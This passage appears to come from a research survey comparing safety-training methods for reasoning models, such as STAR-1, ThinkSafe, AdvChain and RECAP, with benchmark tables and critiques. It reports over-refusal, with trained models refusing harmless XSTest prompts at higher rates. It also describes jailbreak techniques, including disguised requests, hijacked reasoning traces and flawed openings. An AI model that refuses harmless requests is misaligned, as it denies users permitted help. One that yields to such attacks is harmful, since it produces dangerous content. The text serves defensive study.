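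Wang and colleagues wrote their own policies for STAR-1's traces, one for each category of harm, drawing on the published policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and a list of rules. R1 had the matching policy when it wrote a trace, but the student trains without it and has to reproduce the rules from memory. This teaches it the rules but little about how attacks work.

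SafeChain's traces come from a large R1 model with no policy in its prompt. Its filter explains much of why the method does so little for safety. The model writes five responses to each prompt, and the prompt stays in the dataset only if a safety classifier passes all five. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the prompt survives is

$$\alpha^5.$$

A prompt that the model handles safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing the filter, but one that it handles safely half the time has only a 3% chance. The filter therefore discards most of the prompts that the student could have learned from.

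### A cue that the student has to follow up

SafePath also uses fixed text, but it leaves the reasoning to the student. In Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), *SAFEPATH*, the model learns to begin its trace on a harmful prompt with "Let's think about safety first", which is eight tokens long. If $c_1, \dots, c_8$ are those tokens, the loss on a harmful prompt is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{8} \log p_\theta(c_j \mid x_{\text{harm}}, c_{<j}).$$

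The loss depends only on the first eight tokens, so the model has to supply any safety reasoning that follows. The method can therefore work only if the model already knows how to reason about harm.

On the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillate that AdvSafe also uses, Jeung and colleagues cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 10.4% with about four minutes of training, compared with 26.0% for DirectRefusal and 32.5% for SafeChain. Their 8-billion-parameter model, trained to write the cue only at the start of its traces, also repeated it in the middle. It wrote the cue 1.71 times per StrongREJECT prompt, more than eight times per prompt under an automated rewriting attack, and 0.22 times per mathematics problem. They report that adding the cue to the start of the trace without any training also reduced harmful answers. This is good evidence that the model already had some knowledge,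 since its weights did not change.

Other teams did not get these results. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, SafePath hardly reduced harmful answers, and Lee and colleagues found that they rose slightly on StrongREJECT. Shen and colleagues trained their version with LoRA for only 100 updates at a low learning rate, which may have been too little for the model to learn to write the cue. The cue can have a strong effect, but much of it seems to have been suspicion in the SafePath model that refused many of XSTest's harmless prompts.

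### The student as its own teacher

ThinkSafe puts one instruction, which Lee and colleagues call refusal steering, before each harmful prompt. It tells the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The student writes a trace and an answer, and Llama Guard discards any response it labels unsafe. The student answers harmless prompts normally, and Llama Guard filters these answers in the same way. Lee and colleagues then fine-tune the student on both sets of filtered responses, without the instruction.

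Their argument for using the student's own words is mathematical. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the student before training, $\alpha(x)$ the probability that its response to $x$ passes the filter, and $p^+_{\text{ref}}$ its distribution over the responses that pass. For any other distribution $r$ over passing responses, such as a teacher's,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \alpha(x) + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+_{\text{ref}}).$$

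KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term on the right is the same whether the student or a teacher writes the responses. If the student responds safely one time in ten, that term is about 2.3. The second term is zero only if the responses follow the student's own distribution, so a teacher's traces usually pull the student further from its original distribution. Refusal steering also changes the distribution, so ThinkSafe's second term is not zero on harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues prove that it is smaller than a teacher's only under certain conditions.

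The student's own traces were much more familiar to it. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, was 1.55 for Qwen3-1.7B on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's. This supports the claim that self-written traces disturb a model's other abilities less. It doesn't show that the traces explain the danger well, because a shallow explanation could be just as familiar.

The results depend heavily on the student. Averaged over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, the rate of harmful answers fell from 26.0% to 5.6% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 57.9% to 39.2% for the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the student still has safety knowledge from earlier training.

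They tested that assumption indirectly by exchanging data between two students of similar size. Their safety average combines three rates of harmful answers with the rate of refusals on XSTest, so lower is better. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillate on traces from Qwen3-1.7B lowered its average by 14.3 points, while training it on its own traces lowered it by only 8.0. Qwen3-1.7B therefore seems to have had safety knowledge that the distillate lacked. In the other direction, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on the distillate's traces.

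ThinkSafe depends on its steering instruction, which tells the student that a prompt is harmful. Without the instruction, and with SafeChain's five-response filter, Qwen3-8B's safety average (lower is safer) went from 19.6% to 21.3%, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe. So the student can explain the harm when told that a prompt is harmful, but rarely does so unprompted. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same pattern in AdvSafe. In both methods, the judgement that the prompt is harmful comes from outside the student, which learns it during training.

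### Recognising a risk on a second reading

Miao and colleagues tested more directly whether models already know that their answers are harmful. For each prompt that a model had answered harmfully, they showed the model the prompt and its own reasoning trace, then asked whether the trace had considered safety adequately. They call the ability to spot the problem during this review latent safety awareness. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter R1 distillate built on Llama, with counts calculated from their percentages.

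| Benchmark | Prompts with a harmful answer | Of these, flagged on rereading |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 183 of 520 | 150 (82.0%) |
| HEx-PHI | 132 of 300 | 92 (69.7%) |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 40 of 200 | 35 (87.5%) |
| WildJailbreak | 998 of 2,000 | 447 (44.8%) |

The model flagged most of its failures on plain requests but fewer than half on the disguised prompts of WildJailbreak, where knowledge of the attack matters most. Self-review alone would therefore miss most of the disguised prompts that succeed.

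Miao and colleagues report that models flagged between 44.79% and 100% of successful attacks. The 100% comes from Qwen3-8B on XSTest, where the model failed on only one harmful prompt (0.5%). They also say that the share flagged is always higher than the attack success rate, but it is lower for the distillate on WildJailbreak (44.79% against 49.90%). The comparison means little anyway, because the share flagged is a percentage of successful attacks and the attack success rate is a percentage of all prompts.

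A larger problem is that the test, like Yong and Bach's direct questions, included no harmless cases, so it could not identify a model that flags everything. Asking for a safety audit also hints that something may be wrong. Running the same audit on harmless prompts would show how much of the score comes from recognition and how much from a tendency to agree with the question.

Safe Trigger, the training method they built on this result, gives somewhat better evidence. They had each student write reviews of its own traces for 10,000 harmful and 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and trained it to insert such a review between the trace and the answer. Another 10,000 ordinary prompts had answers with no review, so that the student would learn when to leave it out. A second stage used preference training, in which the student learns to favour the better of two responses. They sampled four responses to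 each of 20,000 more jailbreak prompts and scored them:

$$R = \begin{cases} T + S + w_a & \text{safe answer with a review} \\ w_b & \text{safe answer without a review} \\ w_c & \text{harmful answer with a review} \\ 0 & \text{harmful answer without a review} \end{cases} \qquad w_a > w_b > w_c.$$

$T$ is 1 if the trace considers safety sufficiently, and $S$ is 1 if the review is thorough; each is otherwise 0. Because $w_b$ is less than $w_a$, the student gets a higher reward for a safe answer if it also writes a review, even an unnecessary one.

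Averaged over four models, the attack success rate on jailbreak benchmarks fell from 27.21% to 7.79%, while the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts barely changed, from 3.50% to 3.60%. If the students had only become more suspicious, refusals should have risen. Miao and colleagues also report that the students sometimes reviewed a harmless prompt that looked risky, found nothing wrong and answered it. But the training jailbreaks came from WildJailbreak, which is also one of the test sets. The attack success rate there fell from 32.45% to 1.45% for the 70-billion-parameter R1 distillate, but only from 35.40% to 27.10% for Qwen3-32B.

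### Models that can't check their own answers

SInternal starts from the opposite finding, that safety training often leaves models unable to tell whether an answer is safe. The test used answers that three R1 distillates gave to WildJailbreak prompts before safety training. Differently trained versions of each model then judged the answers against a list of safety concerns, and their judgments were scored against Claude Sonnet 4's. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall; 100 is perfect.

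| R1 distillate | Random guessing | Before safety training | After STAR-1 | After reinforcement learning | After SInternal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (Qwen) | 62.4 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| 8B (Llama) | 63.8 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 89.0 |
| 14B (Qwen) | 60.4 | 71.1 | 53.9 | 73.4 | 89.3 |

STAR-1 made the models much safer but worse at judging answers, where all three scored below random guessing. This isn't surprising, because its traces teach a student to examine requests rather than answers. It does suggest that a student can learn to refuse by policy without being able to apply that policy to its own answers.

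SInternal's scores are less impressive than they look. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the critiques that SInternal trained on and also supplied the reference verdicts, so the test measures how well SInternal learned to agree with Claude. The answers also seem unbalanced. If random guessing means a fair coin flip, the random-guessing scores imply that one verdict was correct for roughly 76–88% of the answers. A model that always gave that verdict would score about 91, 94 and 87 on the three rows, beating SInternal on two of them.

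The better evidence is that learning to judge answers also made the models give safer ones. To build the training data, the researchers had the student write eight answers to each prompt. They kept a harmful prompt only if it produced both safe and unsafe answers, and took one of each. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a critique and a verdict for each of the roughly 6,000 answers they kept. The student learned to write these critiques and verdicts, and never trained on a refusal as its own reply to a user.

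After SInternal training, the 7-billion-parameter distillate gave harmful answers to 21.6% of WildJailbreak prompts, down from 56.0%. With STAR-1 training, the rate was 30.0%. STAR-1 did better on the plain requests of StrongREJECT, with a harmful-answer rate of 2.9% against 7.0% for SInternal. But it also cut the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model fully answered from 90.8% to 77.2%, while SInternal cut it to 89.6%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the WildJailbreak rate to 3.2% when starting from the SInternal model, 8.8% from the STAR-1 model and 12.4% from the original distillate.

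The critiques mattered much more than the verdicts. When the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter model on verdicts without critiques, its WildJailbreak rate rose from 6.8% to 22.4%. Its rate on Fortress, another set of disguised requests, rose from 19.2% to 46.8%, close to the untrained model's 52.6%. Dropping the verdict and keeping the critique made almost no difference on either set. This agrees with AdvSafe's ablations, in which explanations also had a much larger effect than refusals, though here too the shorter training text is a possible cause.

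After training, the model also checked the safety of its own possible answers in 50.4% of its traces on attacks, up from 16.0% before, as judged by GPT-4o. When it did check, the answer was nearly always safe. But the checks don't account for the whole improvement, because the published rates imply that responses without a check were also safe more often, about 58% of the time after training and about 17% before.

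SInternal calls its result "intrinsic safety understanding", but the understanding comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which critiques the student's own answers. To test whether it matters whose answers the student studies, the paper swaps the training data of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Each model did better with its own answers than with the other's, by 6 points on WildJailbreak and by 2 to 5 points on the other two benchmarks. This is evidence that a teacher works better when it addresses the student's actual mistakes. The paper reports no test in which a student wrote its own critiques, so it is not evidence that a student could do without a teacher.

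### One student, three teachers

Shen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillate on AdvSafe explanations from three teachers, one of which was the distillate itself. The safety columns give attack success rates in percent, and the last column gives accuracy on school mathematics.

| Teacher | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | AdvBench | Average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
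| No training | 79.75 | 67.09 | 54.20 | 65.77 | 66.70 | 81.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.25 | 6.07 | 4.40 | 1.92 | 6.66 | 85.44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.25 | 17.25 | 25.80 | 9.62 | 25.98 | 84.38 |
| The 7B student itself | 76.75 | 60.70 | 53.45 | 57.31 | 62.05 | 80.52 |

They conclude that a good explanation needs a strong teacher, and that this contradicts ThinkSafe's claim for self-generated data. But in their main comparison, which used the same student, benchmarks and judge, ThinkSafe had an average attack success rate of 31.33%. Self-written traces therefore gave either 31% or 62%, depending on how the student produced them, and differences between judges can't explain that gap.

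Shen and colleagues don't seem to have disadvantaged ThinkSafe either. Their version did better than Lee and colleagues' own on StrongREJECT (28.75% against 41.85%) and WildJailbreak (20.70% against 35.40%), perhaps because its learning rate was ten times higher.

AdvSafe gives the student a much harder task than ThinkSafe does when the student acts as its own teacher. ThinkSafe tells the student to refuse a harmful prompt, while AdvSafe asks for a full three-part explanation of a prompt written to fool a far larger model. A 7-billion-parameter model may do this badly. The resulting model was no safer than one that was trained on the teacher's refusals alone and averaged 62.64%, so the student's own explanations apparently taught it nothing useful.

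Unlike ThinkSafe, AdvSafe also doesn't filter what the teacher writes. This may do little damage when the teacher is V3.2, but a weak teacher probably makes many more mistakes, including traces that accept the disguise. Filtering the 7-billion-parameter model's explanations and training on those that pass would show how much of the gap comes from the missing filter. ThinkSafe's data also includes harmless prompts with normal answers, which help preserve the model's other abilities but probably don't make it safer against attacks.

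The choice of student also matters, and Shen and colleagues ran the teacher comparison only on this distillate. In SInternal's test, it was the only one of the three models that did worse than random guessing at judging answers before any safety training. ThinkSafe's gains on it were also modest. A model that can't tell a safe answer from a harmful one can learn little from itself, and its failure is weak evidence about Qwen3-8B, for which ThinkSafe worked well.

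The gap between the two large teachers is also hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues attribute V3.2's lead to better reasoning, but its style is closer to the R1 distillates', which would favour it over Qwen3-235B regardless of which model understood the attacks better. They also don't say whether they searched for new attacks for each teacher. If they reused the attacks that had beaten V3.2, the other two teachers were explaining attacks that might never have worked on them, which departs from the method's rationale. Familiar style can't fully explain the results, since the student's own traces were the most familiar and worked worst. Comparing the same two large teachers on a Qwen3 student would help to separate style from quality.

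### What each source of knowledge costs

Four of the teams tested the 8-billion-parameter R1 distillate built on Llama. All four used Llama Guard to judge its answers to WildJailbreak, and their scores for the model before safety training were within two points of one another, so their results can be roughly compared. The last two columns show refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts, except for SInternal, where they show the share of those prompts that the model did not fully answer.

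| Method | Author of the safety reasoning | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | The student | 49.70 | 21.15 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Safe Trigger | The student | 49.90 | 17.75 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| STAR-1, as run by Lee and colleagues | R1 | 49.70 | 17.60 | 0.4 | 12.0 |
| SInternal | Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.4 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
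| AdvSafe | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.15 | 5.00 | Not tested | Not tested |

The teams used different amounts of data and different training settings, and these can matter more than the method. As with the 7-billion-parameter distillate, STAR-1 led to far fewer harmful answers when Wang and colleagues updated all the weights (7.2%) than when Lee and colleagues used LoRA (17.6%). Safe Trigger and SInternal also trained on other prompts from WildJailbreak, which should have helped them on this test.

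Even so, a student's own knowledge was enough to remove more than half of the harmful answers to disguised prompts, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless ones. The methods with an outside teacher generally removed more, but the two that have an over-refusal figure also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Lee and colleagues' analysis would predict this trade-off, because a teacher's traces move the student further from its original behaviour on every kind of prompt, including those it already handled well.

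## Training models to correct a wrong line of reasoning

AdvSafe, STAR-1, SafeChain and ThinkSafe all train a student model on reasoning traces that reach a safe answer without a mistake. A student trained only on such traces gets no practice at noticing when its own reasoning has gone wrong. Two research teams have therefore put the adversarial content in the trace instead of the prompt, and train models to recover from flawed reasoning and reach a safe answer.

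### How errors spread through a trace

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, argue that a small deviation in a trace grows step by step until it ends in a harmful answer or a needless refusal, which they call the snowball effect. To measure it, they collected traces on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts from the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillate and from a version trained on STAR-1. They split each trace into steps at blank lines and had GPT-4o score each step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). They kept only the traces that began with scores of 2 or less and ended in an answer that Llama Guard judged harmful. The average score often started below 1.5 and frequently passed 4 in the final steps. On harmless prompts that the models refused, helpfulness scores started above 4.5 and often fell below 2.

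This is weaker evidence than it looks. A trace that starts safe and ends harmful must become more harmful somewhere, so only the shape of the rise is informative, and averaging can hide it. Suppose half the traces jump from 1 to 5 a third of the way through and the other half jump two-thirds of the way through. The average goes from 1 to 3 to 5, although no single trace climbs gradually. The safe start may also mean little, because reasoning models usually begin by restating the request. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to find the part that introduces the problem in 1,000 R1 traces, and GPT-4.1 chose the first section in 985 of them.

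A more direct test is to change the start of a trace and see how this affects the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave one model the first 200 words of another model's trace as the start of its own and let it continue. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to StrongREJECT's prompts, as judged by GPT-4o.

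| Model | Its own trace | Start from the 1.5B distillate | Start from the 32B distillate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillate, 7B | 64.06 | 79.23 | 36.42 |
| R1 distillate, 8B (Llama) | 42.17 | 54.95 | 28.76 |
| R1 distillate, 14B | 32.25 | 52.41 | 30.67 |
| R1 distillate, 32B | 27.80 | 64.86 | 25.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.79 | 23.32 | 15.65 |

Text from the least safe distillate made every model less safe, and more than doubled the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe responses. Text from the safest distillate made the smaller distillates safer but reduced the safety of Qwen3-4B, which was much safer to begin with. In mathematics, a weak model's opening similarly lowered the accuracy of stronger models.

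The models clearly tend to continue in the direction a trace starts in, but that doesn't mean errors grow along the way. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is mostly settled after a fifth of the trace, which suggests that errors often don't need to grow to lead to a bad outcome. "Failure to recover" fits the evidence better than "snowball", and both teams try to train recovery.

### AdvChain: giving in, then recovering

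Zhu and colleagues started from STAR-1's harmful prompts and traces. A teacher model inserted two passages partway through each trace. In the first, the temptation, the reasoning begins to justify the request and explore how to meet it. In the second, the correction, the reasoning identifies the mistake and turns back. The rest of the original trace follows, and the answer is still a refusal. For the novel with the phishing email, such a trace might describe the fraud, conclude that fiction needs realism and start planning a convincing email, then point out that the email would fool real customers too.

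Other examples train the opposite correction, from refusing to helping. The request is harmless but sounds alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. The trace starts to help, wrongly switches to refusing, then corrects the mistake and helps. The full dataset has 800 examples of temptation and 200 of this hesitation, and Zhu and colleagues used it to update all of the student's weights.

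The training loss covers the whole trace, so the student learns to write the wrong reasoning as well as the correction. It may then produce harmful reasoning that it would otherwise have skipped. Zhu and colleagues judged only the final answers, so their results don't show whether this happened.

The table gives their results, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter distillate. RealSafe-R1 is a published model that another team trained on 15,000 safety traces. In the hijacking test, the model had to continue from one of 150 traces in which a teacher had inserted a shift towards compliance.

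| Training | HarmBench, harmful | WildJailbreak disguised, harmful | Hijacked trace, harmful | XSTest harmless, refused | WildJailbreak harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.00 | 26.00 | 74.67 | 16.80 | 10.40 |
| STAR-1 | 8.00 | 17.33 | 54.67 | 42.00 | 33.33 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 14.67 | 66.40 | 60.60 |
| AdvChain | 4.50 | 9.00 | 9.33 | 18.00 | 12.67 |

Zhu and colleagues say that AdvChain performs on a par with RealSafe-R1 despite using a fifteenth of the data. That is roughly true of this model, where AdvChain averaged 5.4% over five safety benchmarks and RealSafe-R1 averaged 3.5%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter distillate the gap was clear, at 9.0% against 3.1%. The more impressive result is that AdvChain got fairly close to RealSafe-R1's safety while refusing hardly more of XSTest's harmless prompts than the untrained model did. RealSafe-R1 refused about two-thirds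 of them.

The refusal rates are probably too high in every row, because Zhu and colleagues counted refusals by matching keywords. They measured a 16.8% refusal rate for the untrained model, compared with 1.2% in Lee and colleagues' test.

AdvChain's advantage over STAR-1 was smaller on stronger students. With Qwen3-4B, STAR-1 did slightly better on plain requests (2.5% against AdvChain's 4.0% on HarmBench), while AdvChain did better on disguised ones (10.68% against STAR-1's 13.33% on WildJailbreak). The two datasets have the same kind of harmful prompts, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the inserted mistakes, but AdvChain also includes 200 harmless requests and STAR-1's 1,000 examples include none.

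The hijacking test closely resembles the training data, because in both a teacher rewrote a safe trace to include a turn towards compliance. The test is therefore good evidence that the student learned the recovery it practised, but weaker evidence that it can recover from other mistakes. AdvChain had little effect on reasoning, with scores changing by between −2.0 and +0.6 points across two models and three mathematics and code benchmarks.

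### RECAP: rewarding any way back

Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning, so nobody has to write the correction. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model writes five reasoning traces for each harmful prompt. The researchers choose one that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe, or the least safe one if none is, and keep its first 500 words. For harmless requests that sound risky, an over-cautious version of the same model writes a trace that leans towards refusal. During training, half of these prompts come with a flawed start to the reasoning already written. The model writes 16 continuations, and judges score only the final answers.

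The objective is a version of the group-based reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1. For a prompt $x$ with continuations $o_1, \dots, o_G$, it is the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\;\sum_{t=t_0(x)}^{|o_i|}\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}\big(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\,\hat A_i\Big), \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

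Here $R_i$ is the reward for the $i$-th answer, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of a token divided by its old probability, and $N$ is the number of tokens that count. Clipping keeps each update small. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are safe and score 1, and the others score 0. Each safe answer has an advantage $\hat A_i$ of about 1.7 and each harmful one about −0.6, so the update makes the safe continuations more likely.

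RECAP mainly changes the starting point $t_0(x)$, which it sets to the first token after the flawed opening. Unlike AdvChain, it therefore never trains the model to write the mistake. But the model must already recover at least occasionally, because it learns only if some continuations score better than others. RECAP makes these recoveries more frequent but doesn't teach the model how to make them.

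Peng and colleagues trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter distilled models on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts likely to trigger refusal, and 3,000 mathematics problems without flawed openings. They compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning on the same prompts, but with no flawed openings on any of them. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent, averaged over three runs.

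| Measure | No training | STAR-1 | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, harmful | 42.17 | 23.00 | 3.19 | 0.32 |
| StrongREJECT with a flawed opening, harmful | 54.95 | 40.58 | 20.77 | 1.30 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 75.60 | 24.50 | 27.10 | 11.25 |
| XSTest harmless, not helped | 9.60 | 21.60 | 22.00 | 8.13 |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 81.00 | 81.80 | 82.20 | 83.60 |

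Ordinary reinforcement learning handled most plain requests, so RECAP's advantage is on flawed openings, disguised prompts and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The gain on WildJailbreak matters most because those prompts have no flawed opening. On the 14-billion-parameter model, RECAP lowered the WildJailbreak rate from 22.40% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 8.35%, but the two methods tied on StrongREJECT and XSTest.

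The lower rates of unsafe answers to harmful prompts and of refusals to harmless ones suggest that the 8-billion-parameter model became better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to refuse. On WildJailbreak and XSTest, $d'$, which measures this ability, is about 0.6 before training, 1.4 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.6 after RECAP. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different benchmarks, so only the comparison between models means much. Human labels also showed the safety gain. Three people labelled 250 answers from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak and found 82.0% safe with ordinary training and 92.8% with RECAP, close to the figures from GPT-4o, the automated judge.

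In an ablation, Peng and colleagues tested whether the openings have to be flawed. When they started the model from safe traces instead, it ended up less safe than with no openings. They think the model earned its reward by following the safe text and so learned little. The flaw therefore matters, not just the extra text. AdvSafe's experiments lack this sort of control. Putting a flawed opening on every harmful prompt also did damage, because the model then failed to learn how to start reasoning safely by itself.

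Peng and colleagues credit the improvement to self-reflection, which appeared in 74.2% of the RECAP model's WildJailbreak traces and 43.9% of the ordinarily trained model's. But when they replaced the entire trace with flawed reasoning, so that the models had to answer immediately, the ordinarily trained model gave harmful answers to 29.71% of StrongREJECT's prompts and the RECAP model to 1.92%. Reflection in the trace can't explain that gap, because neither model had a chance to reflect. RECAP must also have taught the model to give less weight to bad reasoning when it answers.

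They describe this test as adaptive, along with another that repeats the flawed opening up to three times. Both target RECAP's weak point, but the flawed text comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter distillate, not from a search against the trained model, so a persistent attacker might do better.

### AltTrain: judging the request first

Yeonjun In and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, in the structure of the reasoning. Developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code, where the model first works out what the task is and then solves it, without checking in between whether it should. On this account, the models identify a request as harmful but go on to solve it anyway.

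To test this, they gave 13 models 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones from XSTest, and compared the probabilities each model gave to "harmful" and "benign" as a description of the request. Reasoning models and ordinary chat models both separated the two sets almost perfectly, yet only the reasoning models often gave harmful answers. Yong and Bach's similar test had no harmless requests, so this is better evidence that the models know which requests are harmful. But the test covers only plain requests, and its question prompts the model to think about harm.

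The method, AltTrain, adds the missing step. Each training trace begins with a sentence that introduces the request, followed by a sentence in which GPT-4o judges whether the request is harmful and explains why. A fixed sentence then ends the reasoning if the request is harmful; otherwise, the trace continues with the rest of R1's solution. The dataset has about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests, drawn at random from SafeChain. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour on one GPU, whereas RECAP used 32 GPUs for a model of that size.

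The 8-billion-parameter distillate's average rate of harmful answers across six sets of plain and disguised requests fell from 83.5% to 4.8%, compared with 17.6% for STAR-1. The 7-billion-parameter distillate's average rate fell from 82.2% to 14.3%, but it still gave harmful answers to 36.8% of WildJailbreak's prompts. Reasoning accuracy changed by no more than about three points for either model.

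The evidence that structure is the cause is less convincing. Qwen3-4B is also a reasoning model, and it gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's prompts in Peng and colleagues' test, so training on problem-solving can't be enough to make a model unsafe. When In and colleagues removed each step in turn, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 31.5% without the sentence about harm, so about three-quarters of the improvement didn't depend on that sentence. Without the introduction, the rate fell further, to 1.7%, and reasoning accuracy rose by a point, though the same change lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.5 points. The introduction may protect reasoning in some models, but it isn't essential for safety.

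The results also depend heavily on the mix of examples. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model, with $d'$ calculated from the published rates.

| Training data | Harmful answers (%) | XSTest harmless refused (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, none harmless | 2.3 | 84.4 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 examples, 100 harmless | 14.3 | 31.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 examples, 500 harmless | 73.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
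| 3,000 examples | 10.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

With 1,000 examples, changing the share of harmless requests mostly affected how readily the model refused. With 3,000, the model became much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The improvement may have come from the greater variety of examples or from the additional updates, since the number of passes through the data was apparently the same.

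### Reasoning-to-Defend: a label on every step

Another team, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, have the model judge its own reasoning instead of the request. A 70-billion-parameter R1 model writes traces for harmful requests from AdvBench and for ordinary instructions. Each step ends with a label that marks it as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking, which Llama Guard helps to assign. The student learns to write the steps and labels, and an extra loss pushes it towards the right label $t^+$ and away from the opposite one $t^-$:

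$$-\log \sigma\big(\log p_\theta(t^+) - \log p_\theta(t^-)\big) = -\log \frac{p_\theta(t^+)}{p_\theta(t^+) + p_\theta(t^-)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. If the student gives the right label a probability of 0.6 and the opposite label 0.3, the loss is about 0.41.

In tests on 100 harmful requests with three kinds of transferred attack, the method cut attack success on the 7-billion-parameter distillate from 69% to 24% with automated rewriting, from 63% to 3% with optimised strings, and from 11% to 6% with jailbreaks written by people. The tested models complied with harmless XSTest prompts about as often as before. Removing the labels from the training data raised the three rates to 33%, 11% and 13%, a small difference on 100 prompts. Removing them had a larger effect on other models, of up to 45 percentage points.

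Ending the reasoning early had little effect on attack success, which was 30%, 5% and 8% on the same distillate when responses averaged 36 words instead of 483. The model therefore got most of its safety from changes training had made to its weights, and little from checking each step as it reasoned. This agrees with RECAP's result when the model had no chance to reason.

### Whether recovery needs an understanding of the attacker

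The four methods and AdvSafe teach noticeably different things.

| Method | Mistakes in the training traces | What the model practises | Harmless requests in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSafe | None | Explaining the attack, then refusing | None |
| AltTrain | None | Judging the request, then refusing or solving it | 100 of 1,000 |
| Reasoning-to-Defend | Unsafe steps, with labels | Judging each step of its reasoning | Ordinary instructions |
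| AdvChain | A lapse in the middle | Naming the lapse and turning back | 200 of 1,000 |
| RECAP | A flawed opening | Reaching a good answer from a bad start | 4,000 of 5,000 |

AltTrain teaches models to recognize an attack, while AdvChain and RECAP teach them to recover after their reasoning has gone wrong. Recovery also requires some recognition, but often of something easier to see. A model reading the request to write an email for a novel has to see past the fiction to find the fraud. Once it starts drafting the email, the fraud is explicit. The model can then stop without working out why the novel made the request look innocent, so it needs only the first and last parts of threat comprehension.

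In one such example from Peng and colleagues, a prompt hid the name of a gun accessory in unusual characters. Both the ordinarily trained model and the RECAP model worked out what the user wanted, but only the RECAP model then considered whether providing it might be illegal, and it refused.

RECAP's training data also suggests that recovery doesn't require knowledge of attackers. Its harmful prompts come from a general safety dataset, and its flawed openings come from weak models that nobody was attacking. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 10.12% of WildJailbreak's prompts after training on openings by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and to 9.35% after training on openings by the 7-billion-parameter distillate. On the 8-billion-parameter distillate, RECAP cut harmful answers to WildJailbreak by 85%, and AdvSafe cut them by 90%. RECAP's reduction was close to AdvSafe's even though its training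 doesn't explain any attacks, but their judges and training differ too much to rank them.

However, a model can recover only if the harm becomes visible in its reasoning. In Miao and colleagues' test, the model that reread its own traces often missed the harm in disguised requests. RECAP's 8-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to between 15% and 21% of requests disguised as code. A model that recovers late may also have already written something dangerous in its trace, which AdvChain's and RECAP's safety scores don't count as a failure. Recognising the attack at the start would avoid this problem, which is the best argument for teaching this skill even to a model that recovers well.

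## Attacker and defender as players in a game

AdvSafe finishes its search for attacks before the student starts training, and RECAP takes its flawed openings from models that don't change. The student therefore keeps practising on the same material after it has learned to resist it. In co-training, the attacker keeps changing as the defender does. Researchers describe this as a game and use game theory to make claims about how safe the defender should become.

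### From image classifiers to language models

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a tiny change to its pixels. In 2018, Madry and colleagues wrote the remedy as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner problem is to find the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most increases the classifier's loss $L$ on image $x$ with label $y$. The outer problem is to adjust the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images. Each update therefore trains the classifier on attacks against its current weights.

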